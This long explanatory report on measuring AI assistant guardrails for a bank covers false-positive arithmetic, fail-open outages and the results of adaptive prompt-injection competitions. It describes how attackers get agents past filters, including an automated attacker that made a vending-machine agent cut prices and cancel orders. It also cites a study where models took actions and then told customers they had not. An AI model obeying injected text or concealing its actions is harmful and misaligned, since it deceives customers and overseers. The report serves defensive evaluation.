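A regression set is a fixed list of tests that the bank reruns after each change to see quickly whether something that used to work has stopped working. This would help the many start-ups that told Lu and colleagues they had little confidence in their updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic gates that block an update if it fails the tests. The bank can't block a change it doesn't know about, so it also needs to run the set on a schedule.

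A regression set can reveal failures only on the requests it contains. If an update breaks one request in 1,000, a random set of 300 has only a 26% chance of including a broken one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, therefore recommends adding a fresh set of different inputs at each update. It also proposes measuring drift as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or passing the customer to staff. This measure can't detect a wrong fee if both versions give an answer, so the bank also has to grade the content.

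The bank also needs to know how often an unchanged assistant gives different outcomes for the same request. Suppose that on every request the assistant chooses its usual outcome 94% of the time and one particular alternative 6% of the time. Two runs of the same version would then differ on about 11% of requests. The bank should run the old version twice and use the rate of disagreement as the baseline, or it will mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an update.

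In parallel running, the old and new versions both receive live requests, but only the old version's replies reach customers. This tests the new version on what customers are asking now. Staff can grade the cases where the two versions disagree, though this misses errors that both make. The test is also less informative after the first message, because the customer is replying to the old version. The bank can't move the same money twice, so the new version has to act on a copy of the banking software, where some real tool failures won't occur.

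Parallel running also can't detect a change in the system already serving customers, so staff have to grade a regular random sample of live conversations. Suppose they grade 200 a week, accuracy is normally 94%, and they investigate whenever 19 or more answers are wrong. They would raise a false alarm in about one week in 30. If accuracy fell to 90%, they would have about a 63% chance of noticing in any given week. A sample of this size would reveal almost nothing about rare failures, so the bank should separately review a much larger share of transfers, where errors cost more.

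There is no agreed schedule for this monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists drift detection as a challenge and how often to monitor as an open question. The bank can at least estimate how many more wrong answers customers would receive between tests if accuracy fell. If it sends 10,000 replies a day and accuracy falls from 94% to 90% just after a quarterly test, customers will receive about 36,000 additional wrong answers before the next one.

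## How is the effectiveness of a guardrail measured?

The bank's guardrails blocked 496 of 500 adversarial prompts, but a filter that blocked every message, including those from ordinary customers, would have blocked all 500. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 496 prompts would have caused harm without the guardrails.

### The four outcomes of a decision

A guardrail can catch a violation or miss it, and it can let a harmless case through or wrongly block it. The miss rate is a share of the violations, and the false positive rate is a share of the harmless cases. Evaluators also use two other rates:

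recall = violations caught / all violations = 1 − miss rate

precision = violations caught / all cases blocked

*Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that checks draft emails for personal data and forbidden promises. On 29 labelled drafts, the filter caught 11 of 16 violations (recall 0.688) and blocked 4 of 13 acceptable drafts (false positive rate 0.308). Its precision was 0.733.

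The individual errors show what to repair. The filter looked for fixed patterns, so it missed a bank account number in lower case, a card number with dots between the digits and a promise whose wording matched none of the patterns. It also wrongly blocked a 16-digit order reference that looked like a card number. Adding patterns might catch more disguised card numbers, but would probably block more order references too.

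Grynets and colleagues wrote the drafts themselves and designed many of them to get past the filter's known patterns. They warn that the rates describe how the filter fails and don't estimate how often it would fail on real email. The set is also very small, with only 16 violations, so the exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 41% to 89%.

They also advise against judging a guardrail by how often it blocks, because a high block rate could mean that it blocks everything. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the filter on Uber's customer-facing assistants. If the bank's filter blocked 1% of messages in May and 2% in June, attacks might have doubled, or a new card product might have led customers to use words that trigger the filter. Someone has to label a sample of messages to find out. At Uber, a stronger model first labels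 messages without seeing the filter's decisions. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million messages a month, and 1 in 1,000 is hostile. The filter catches 99.2% of the hostile messages and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
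|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages | 992 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,982 | 989,018 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 992 / 10,982, or 9%, so about ten of every 11 blocked messages come from customers who did nothing wrong. In a test with 500 hostile and 500 harmless prompts, the same filter would block 496 of the first and five of the second, for a precision of 99%. The filter is equally good in both cases, but hostile messages are much rarer in use. With *b* for the share of messages that are hostile (the base rate), *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

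precision = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

For half the alarms to be genuine, the bank would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the summary also gives the base rate in the test.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides the problem. The filter's accuracy is 99.0%, but a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.9%, because its only errors would be letting through the 1,000 hostile messages.

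Whether a precision of 9% is tolerable depends on what happens after a block. If the assistant asks the customer to rephrase, most people will lose only a few seconds. If staff review each blocked message for two minutes, the reviews will take about 366 hours a month. If the bank freezes the customer's account after each block, it will lock out thousands of innocent customers.

The bank can estimate its false positive rate from a sample of blocked messages and the total number of messages. Misses are much harder to find by sampling, because only about 1 in 124,000 of the messages let through is hostile. The bank needs deliberate tests to measure its miss rate.

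The false positive rate also depends on which harmless messages the testers use. A filter that never blocks "When do you open?" may still block "Someone stole my card and is spending my money". The bank should test the filter on real customer messages and, separately, on harmless messages about theft, fraud and debt.

Some requests combine permitted and forbidden parts, and testers have to decide whether to label them as ones to block or allow. Uber's filter blocked 92% of such messages in a benchmark. Its false positive rate was 3.6% when Pal and colleagues labelled them as ones to block and 17.1% when they labelled them as ones to allow, although the filter's decisions were identical. The bank faces this choice when a customer asks it to block a stolen card and recommend shares in the same message, and refusing the whole message would leave the card active.

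A false-alarm rate per message can also understate the effect on customers. If each harmless message has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, a customer who sends 15 has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. In Sigdel and Baral's study, the strictest rules wrongly blocked only 6.7% of harmless tool calls, but the share of tasks completed fell by about four-fifths. A task that needs several calls can fail because one is blocked, or because it reaches a limit on the number of calls.

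### Moving the threshold

Many filters give each message a score or a severity level, and the deployer chooses the level at which to block. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless messages. Microsoft's content filter, for example, can block material of low severity and above, medium and above, or high only. A supplier could accurately report the miss rate at the strictest setting and the false positive rate at the loosest, so a buyer needs both rates at the setting it will use.

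Suppose the bank could loosen its filter so that it caught 95% of hostile messages and blocked 0.1% of harmless ones. Each month it would miss 50 hostile messages instead of eight, but raise 999 false alarms instead of 9,990. If each false alarm cost €5 in staff time, the bank would save about €45,000. The looser setting would be cheaper unless the 42 additional misses cost more than about €1,070 each on average. The bank might therefore use the looser setting for questions about fees and the stricter one for transfers.

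Choosing between filter models can involve the same compromise. Pal and colleagues compared several small models for Uber's filter. One let through 11% of adversarial requests but accepted only 49% to 67% of legitimate ones, depending on the test set. Uber chose a model that let through 15% of adversarial requests and accepted 99% to 100% of legitimate ones. The first model would have ranked higher if the comparison had covered only adversarial requests.

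Some guardrails can flag a case without blocking it. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that check an agent's tool calls against a company's policy and choose one of five responses, from "pass" to "block". Before training, one guard flagged 96.7% of violating calls as needing at least verification, but attacks still succeeded in 19.6% of test episodes because only "block" stopped a call. After training, it flagged almost the same share, and attacks succeeded in 8.2% of episodes. The guard had mostly learnt to block violations that it was already flagging. If the bank reports a detection rate, it should also say what happens to a detected transfer.

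### Policies that general filters don't cover

A guardrail that performs well on general harms can still perform poorly on a bank's own rules. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) tested four general-purpose filters on messages from four red-teaming exercises with financial question-answering systems. In their default settings, the filters caught only 7% to 22% of the user messages that broke a policy for financial services. Each filter wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of 649 ordinary business questions.

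The researchers then added the financial rules to the filters' instructions. The best recall rose to only 35%, and the filter that achieved it now blocked 32.8% of the ordinary questions. They suspect the filters had learnt their original categories too firmly for new instructions to change them. Newer filters may follow instructions better, but a supplier's statement that its filter accepts custom policies is not evidence that the filter can enforce them.

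Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored zero in every risk category on two sets of financial rules in *Poly-Guard* (2025). The filter's main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which helps explain the scores. A customer's request for help hiding income from a lender, for example, contains none of the language it is designed to detect.

Specialised filters can do better. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model as a filter, using cases generated from Chinese financial regulations. They compared filters by F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. On users' questions, their filter scored 90.2 and the best general model 78.7. On the assistant's answers, the scores were 85.4 and 64.1. The training and test cases came from the same process, so the gap may be smaller on a bank's own messages. F1 ignores the harmless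 messages that a filter correctly lets through, so the bank would still need the false positive rate.

Guardrails can also miss requests outside an assistant's purpose. Pal and colleagues tested an LLM judge that had only a general description of each assistant. It caught 92.6% of adversarial messages but only 57.3% of those outside the assistant's purpose, many of which would have been acceptable to a different assistant. With a refined list of permitted purposes, the judge caught 93.5% of out-of-purpose messages without blocking any more of the legitimate ones. With a list of forbidden purposes, it caught only 14.5%, since nobody can list everything that, for example, a banking assistant shouldn't do.

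A filter that enforces each rule correctly on its own may still fail when several apply at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested chatbots in 30 invented companies on requests that involved more than one policy and found an error rate of 33.1%. For example, a customer might ask a bank's assistant to explain a charge on a joint account and waive it, which would require the assistant to apply its rules on privacy, explanations and refunds together. A test set with one rule per question would not include such requests.

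### What the guardrail adds to the system

A filter's recall measures how well it recognises violations, not how much harm it prevents. In the financial red-teaming exercises, 57% of the users' messages broke the policy but only 11% of the systems' answers did, because the systems answered many of the forbidden requests acceptably or did not answer them. An input filter that blocked all these requests would have perfect recall, even though many of them would not have led to a harmful answer. It would also miss violations that start in the answer, as in the 2.9% of Dou and colleagues' test cases where a harmless question had an answer that broke the rules.

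To measure what a guardrail adds, testers can run the same cases with it on and off. Suppose the bank switches off its filters in a test copy and sends the 500 adversarial prompts again. The model refuses most of them, but 40 lead to harm, such as a leaked balance or an unauthorised transfer. With the filters on, only two lead to harm, so the filters prevented 38 harms, not 496. The bank should also run harmless requests with the filters on and off, and count how many customers get what they asked for each time.

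In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had four open-weight models each handle 156 cases in a simulated retail bank, with and without a reviewer that checked every proposed action and message. The reviewer was a second copy of the same model. Violations fell from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, or from about 60 to 40 of the 624. Refusals of permitted requests did not rise (1.6% without the reviewer and 1.4% with it).

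The reviewer blocked at least one action in about 88 cases, but the net reduction in violations was only 20. It removed 24 violations, and four others occurred only when it was present. A supplier that counted blocked actions would have greatly overstated the benefit. The reviewer also made no difference on the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, which the models handled correctly in 66.7% of cases with or without it. Huyut suggests that the reviewer made the same mistakes with dates as the model it was checking. Ordinary software that counts the days would be a better guardrail for this rule.

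Huyut scored the models' actions as well as their messages to customers. In 26% of violations, the model took an action and then told the customer it had not, so the conversation alone looked like a correct refusal.

The measured effect of a guardrail also depends on what it is compared with. In Shang and colleagues' main test, an agent that had not seen the company's policy broke it in 98.5% of the episodes designed to cause a violation. Putting the policy in the agent's instructions reduced this to 14.8%. Their separate guard, which checked the actions of the agent that had not seen the policy, reduced it to 8.2%. A supplier could truthfully advertise a fall from 98.5% to 8.2%, but for a bank that already writes its rules into the system prompt, the relevant comparison is between 14.8% and 8.2%. The separate guard also rejected slightly fewer harmless requests (7.5%, against 8.8% for the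 agent with the policy). The test used invented policies and fixed attacks, so these rates don't predict what would happen at a bank.

### Unprotected routes and outages

A guardrail protects only the inputs and outputs it checks. As of November 2025, Microsoft's documentation stated that its content filter did not apply to audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. Microsoft had trained and tested the filter's four main categories in eight languages and warned that quality might vary in others. If the bank added voice messages, it would have to check that the transcripts passed through a text filter before reaching the assistant.

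Uber's guardrail checks the user's message and the final reply, but not the actions the assistant takes in between. The bank can test for such gaps by sending the same forbidden request through the app, the website, the API and an uploaded document. It should also try to call the transfer tool directly. For each attempt, the logs should show which guardrails ran and what result each one returned.

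Long messages may need a separate test. Uber's system rejects prompts above a length limit before they reach the filter model, and these prompts make up 2.1% of its traffic. A buyer should ask whether a supplier's false positive rate includes prompts rejected for length.

Guardrails can also be slow or unavailable. A system fails open if it continues without the check, and fails closed if it stops. Microsoft's documentation says that if its filter is down or too slow, "your request will still complete without content filtering". The reply has the normal success code, with a note elsewhere that the filter did not run. Unless the bank's software checks for that note, it will pass unfiltered replies to customers without anyone noticing.

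Even brief outages can add substantially to the errors that the bank measured. If the filter fails to run on 0.5% of messages and the system lets them through (fails open), the miss rate for hostile messages rises from 0.8% to about 1.3%. If the system blocks them instead (fails closed), the bank will block nearly 5,000 more harmless messages a month. During an outage, the bank might accept unfiltered answers about opening hours, but it should stop transfers.

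Grynets and colleagues tested outages in a gate that approves or blocks an email system's actions. The gate blocked actions under every outage they simulated. They also found that an early design would have saved these blocks as final decisions, so a brief fault could have caused a permanent refusal. In the corrected design, the gate evaluates the request again after the service recovers. The bank should therefore disconnect its filter, slow it down and make it return nonsense, and check that legitimate transfers work again once the filter recovers.

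Because the gate follows fixed rules, Grynets and colleagues could test every combination of action type, department and escalation status, along with hostile wording in the drafts. They checked that the gate never approved an action with a recipient outside the company. Their first version of this requirement would have ruled out a legitimate support ticket, so they corrected it. The bank could similarly test its €500 rule with amounts just below and above the limit for every type of account.

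### Harm that depends on earlier steps

An action may be safe or harmful depending on what happened before it. For example, emailing a customer's statement is normal if the bank has verified the address, but it is a data leak if someone has changed the address without authorization. A guardrail that checks only the command to send the statement can't distinguish between the two cases.

*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 risky workflows of this kind. In a quarter of them, harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined. In the others, the recipient is wrong, an approval is missing or the agent has drifted from the user's request. Each workflow is paired with a harmless one that ends with the same action, so a guardrail can't succeed by blocking that action every time. The benchmark also has 54 risky tasks in which the violation is easier to see.

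A guardrail's effectiveness can be assessed with three measures. Residual risk is the share of risky workflows in which a violation remains after the guardrail has acted. A benign false positive occurs when the guardrail blocks, rewrites or escalates the harmless counterpart of a risky workflow. Task success is the share of harmless workflows that the agent completes with the guardrail in place.

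An LLM judge that saw only the final action detected nine of the 100 violations. When it also saw the earlier steps and relevant records, and had to work out the state of the workflow from them, it detected 96. Cong and colleagues used this second judge to measure how much risk several guardrails left:

| Guardrail | Residual risk, short tasks with a visible violation | Residual risk, violation visible in the final action | Residual risk, violation visible only from the workflow's state | Task success |
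|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keyword filter | 50% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama Guard 3 (a general filter) | 67% | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Rules for each step | 13% | 76% | 100% | 98% |
| Rules that also use earlier steps | 17% | 50% | 92% | 98% |
| LLM judge of the current action | 10% | 25% | 67% | 96% |
| GuardAgent (reasons about earlier steps) | 8% | 17% | 39% | 94% |

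Rules that checked each step separately would have looked effective in a test with only short tasks, but they stopped none of the violations that depended on the workflow's state. Giving the rules access to the earlier steps helped only slightly. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about those steps, left the least risk but had the lowest task success.

Cong and colleagues also audited four weeks of work by an online retailer's marketing agent. Residual risk was 61%, even though the agent looked safe by the usual measures, with violations in 8% of outcomes and a task success rate of 92%. Much of the difference between residual risk and the violation rate came from actions that had not yet caused harm, such as preparing to send a campaign draft containing internal prices to an outside platform. The researchers replayed each flagged action in a sandbox and counted only those that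 produced a violation. They blocked nothing in the live system, so the audit doesn't show how well the agent would have worked with the check in place.

The detection rate from final actions alone is low partly because Cong and colleagues wrote the 100 workflows so that the last step would look harmless. The benchmark therefore can't show how common such violations are. The residual risk figures also depend on an LLM judge, though it agreed closely with human reviewers. The ranking of the guardrails is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

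The bank could build similar pairs from its own procedures. In one version, a customer asks for a new card after staff have confirmed a change of address. In the other, the request is identical but nobody has confirmed the change. A guardrail should allow the first and stop the second.

Checking every action this way would bring back the problem of false alarms. Cong and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless twins. If 1 in 1,000 of the bank's actions were a violation and the same rates held, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary actions, which resemble violations less than the twins do. In the retailer's audit, the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases, but even at that rate only about 4% of the bank's alarms would be genuine. The bank could limit the check to transfers, new cards and changes of contact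 details, and have staff call the customer before refusing anything.

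## Do guardrails hold when attackers adapt?

Many guardrails that stop almost every attack on a fixed list fail once attackers can see how the guardrails respond and try something else. The bank's 500 adversarial prompts were a fixed list, which the testers wrote before seeing how the assistant would reply, and nobody followed up a blocked prompt with a better one. A fraudster can learn from a refusal, perhaps by noticing which subjects the assistant avoids, and change the next message.

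### What a fixed list measures

Developers often build defences using public lists of known attacks. A filter that has learnt to recognise those attacks will block them, but its score is little evidence of how well it blocks others. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Nasr and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against twelve published defences. An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences it tested, with success rates above 50%.

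Attacks sometimes have a low success rate because the model itself resists them, whether or not it has a guardrail. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, found that a standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any added defence, so any filter in front of that model would seem to stop nearly all such attacks. Newly generated attacks succeeded at nontrivial rates against most of the defences that had stopped the standard one. In a few cases they succeeded less often than the standard attack, partly because the benchmark forbids copies of its starting examples. Testers should therefore run both standard and newly generated attacks.

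The size of the drop in protection is harder to establish. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had stopped most fixed attacks. But the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a vulnerable subset of 40, so part of the difference may come from cases that were harder to defend.

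Some guardrails hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks from a language model that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. When ordinary application code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. The attacker was trying to extract particular secrets, which software can search for. The bank could use the same kind of check for account numbers, but not for misleading advice.

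### Young's test of ten filters

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested how well filters work on prompts that are probably new to them. The study tested ten openly available filter models, from companies including Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets. The other 145 were new, and many presented a request as business, research or a personal emergency.

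Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, classifying 85.3% of the prompts correctly. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in some filters' training data, and concludes that buyers should judge filters mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts.

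However, the two sets also differ in how many harmless prompts they contain. According to the study's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. The harmless prompts raise the public score of any filter that blocks very little. Young also reports how each filter did on all the harmful prompts together, which is enough to estimate its score on the harmful prompts in each set:

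| Filter | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful prompts only, public | Harmful prompts only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The estimates are ranges because the study doesn't report how each filter classified the ten harmless new prompts.

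Qwen3Guard's drop is still about as large as Young reported. But LlamaGuard missed roughly four out of five harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point gap disappears. Granite-Guardian's small gap doesn't show that it works well either, because it caught about half the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones.

Qwen3Guard's fall is also too large to be chance, since Young puts the margin of error for 145 prompts at about eight points. Contamination or the framing of the prompts could explain it. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful or use well-known tricks, while many of the new ones sound like requests from a colleague. The new prompts could therefore be harder to classify even for a filter that had never seen the public ones.

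Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's examples of attacks include a bereaved customer asking for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. A general safety filter that allows these may be working as its developer intended. The labellers of the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't show that the filters' policies forbid such requests.

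Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that the prompts written for it may favour styles expected to succeed. A follow-up could reword the public prompts slightly while keeping their style. If Qwen3Guard missed many of the reworded prompts, memorisation would be the likelier cause. If it still caught them, the framing or the labels would be the likelier cause.

Two of the filters answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. The bank's software would then receive no verdict, so the effect would depend on whether the system lets unclassified prompts through or blocks them.

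Every filter received each of Young's new prompts once, and nobody revised a prompt after a filter blocked it. The results therefore show how well filters handle unfamiliar requests, but an attacker who adapted to Qwen3Guard might get more prompts past it than Young did.

### What public competitions found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest public test with human attackers who could adapt. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition in March and April 2025, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents running on 22 models break their policies in 44 simulated settings. They saw each response immediately and could revise their attack. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation the organisers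 targeted.

Participants could attack the agent directly, by talking to it, or indirectly, through something it read, such as an email or a web page. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

Attacks also worked on models other than the ones participants had developed them for. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. The models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one attempt, and most approached 100% with ten. These percentages would be much lower for new attacks, because the organisers had kept only attacks that had already worked on some model.

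A later competition tested newer models and set a harder goal. Attackers had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and show no sign of it in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

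When the researchers reran a selection of the successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A vendor can get a misleadingly good score by testing its product only with attacks that have beaten weak models. The bank can check for this by asking which models the vendor's test attacks had already beaten.

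Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-exchange attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The rates don't cover attacks that take several exchanges.

### Results for models from late 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 provides the strongest evidence that a score depends on the attacker. On 1,804 fixed attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, attackers had a 1.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, and a 4.8% chance against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan also ran two automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. It had trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets.

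| Coding test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker | 9.3% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.7% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger attacker | 56.9% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios | 90.9% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger attacker, with a separate detector for injected instructions | 12.8% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios | 18.2% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |

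Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one, with the same models and scenarios in both tests. A buyer choosing on the earlier result alone would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

The stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 all came from requests that a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests had sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter sent about 64% of the requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter had therefore exposed the system to a different risk from the one it was meant to reduce, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this.

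Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, since real attackers know less about the system they are targeting and risk being detected if they keep trying. Attacks succeeded far less often in other settings. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, a trained attacker succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a browser, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. The browser test was closer to a fixed list of attacks, though, because the testers had developed them on an older model.

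OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports large improvements. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Even if every attempt were independent, 15 attempts at the internal failure rate of 0.21% would give an attacker only about a 3% chance of success, compared with the 8.5%. The remaining difference must come from the attacks, the scenarios or the scoring. Part of it may be because OpenAI trained the model against the same family of automated attackers that it used in the internal test.

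### What a robustness figure has to state

A robustness figure should be reported with a description of the attack used in the test. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave one prompt injection score, 0.963, which covered only known attacks on a single type of connection to outside data. The setting alone can also change the result greatly. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 had no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but through a graphical interface with safeguards on, the attacker had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt.

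Whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario matters as much as the setting. In the later competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. In Anthropic's test, adding the detector reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the attacker still succeeded in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without it. The detector would therefore help very little against an attacker who can make 200 attempts, although it would help greatly against someone with only one.

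Even within one study, success rates may use different denominators. The 2025 competition had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports rates of 1.5% to 6.7% for individual models but an average of 12.7%. An average can't lie outside the range of the figures it comes from, so the competition must have calculated the average and the individual rates differently.

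The attacker's access covers what testers could see and change. Someone who uses the bank's assistant through the app sees only its replies. An insider might also see the system prompt or the filter's score for each message, and could use that information to adjust an attack much faster. The bank should say which level of access its testers had, because a system that resists outsiders may not resist a former employee of the filter's vendor.

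Skill, time and money also affect the result. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest post-training runs, which refine a model after its initial training. In a copy of the later competition, the attacker found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so the bank's attackers don't have it, but its results show that human attempts may fail more because of the attackers' limits than because of the guardrail's strength.

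GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, then used what it had learnt on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker who can rehearse on a copy may need very few attempts on the real system, so the bank can't rely on blocking accounts after several suspicious messages.

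Finally, the bank should consider how harmful each miss is. It could still launch after four misses that produced rude poems, but it should not launch after one that moved a customer's savings without the second check.

### Effort to first success

The time and money a capable attacker needs for the first harmful success can be more informative than the attack success rate. Testers can lower that rate by adding weak attempts, even if the system stays the same, but those attempts don't change how much effort the successful attack took.

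A percentage also doesn't show the order in which attempts failed and succeeded. Suppose one tester made all 500 attempts in the bank's test, and only the last four succeeded. The miss rate is 0.8%, but the tester has probably found a method that will work again. If the four successes were scattered and the tester couldn't repeat any of them, the same 0.8% would be less worrying.

Something similar may have happened in the later competition. Successes generally grew in proportion to attempts, but for several models they rose faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may have found effective strategies at that point and reused them. One template worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

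Executives can also compare the effort an attack takes with the attacker's likely gain. For example, the bank might report that two professional testers, with the same access as a customer, took 30 hours to make the assistant transfer money without the second check. Few criminals would spend that long on an attack that works once and yields at most €500, but 30 hours is little work for one they can reuse on thousands of accounts.

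If nobody succeeds, the bank can report only a minimum for the effort a successful attack takes, such as "no unauthorised transfer in 80 hours of testing". It also has to show that the testers' methods work. *RAISED* (2026) ran an automated adaptive attack on its own defence, but the attack tool never got a signal it could use to improve. The paper does not count the tool's failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. The bank could first run its attack tools on a copy of the assistant with the guardrails off. If the tools fail there too, their failure against the guardrails is little evidence that the guardrails work.

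Effort is a rough measure because testers differ in skill and luck, and a result from two people could easily have been half or double what it was. The result also goes out of date as automated attackers improve. The bank should use several testers and repeat the exercise when attackers get better tools.

### When fixed tests are enough

A security manager at the bank might object that few customers are professional attackers. Most people who misuse a customer assistant are bored, curious or annoyed, and many copy something they found online. Fixed tests cover much of this misuse cheaply, and the bank can repeat them after every update. Two facts support this view. GOV.UK Chat's guardrails stopped every recognised attempt to trick it, and the competitions gave attackers more information than they would normally have.

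The objection is reasonable for an assistant that only answers questions from the bank's own pages. It can't move money or reveal another customer's records, so a successful attack would mostly just embarrass the bank. A fixed list of test prompts may be enough if the bank updates it regularly and includes some new prompts that the filter's vendor has never seen.

The share of customers with bad intentions is a poor measure of the risk to an agent that reads text from outsiders and can act on it. The attacker doesn't have to be a customer, and the user who triggers the attack may be innocent. One skilled person can also reach many systems. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

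Results for direct attacks don't carry over to indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red and 3.77% of indirect ones. A bank that tested only the prompts customers type would have seen only the lower failure rate.

The bank's assistant can move money, so the bank needs to list all the text the assistant reads that an outsider could have written. This might include the reference on an incoming payment, an invoice a customer uploads or a shop's message about a refund. If the assistant reads any of these in a conversation where it can also make transfers, the bank should pay for adaptive testing of that route.

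The bank could also remove the route by hiding payment references from the assistant while a transfer is in progress, or by having the permission layer accept only transfers that the customer has confirmed on a separate screen. Dziemian and colleagues likewise recommend designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. Testers would then try to get money out without the customer's confirmation, a narrower task than finding every wording that might mislead the model.

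## How far do internal and independent results differ?

Independent tests of an AI system often produce worse results than its maker's own tests, but the gap varies widely, and sometimes the independent result is better. Few products have both kinds of result. Medicine has the best-documented cases, because hospital records show whether a predicted illness later occurred.
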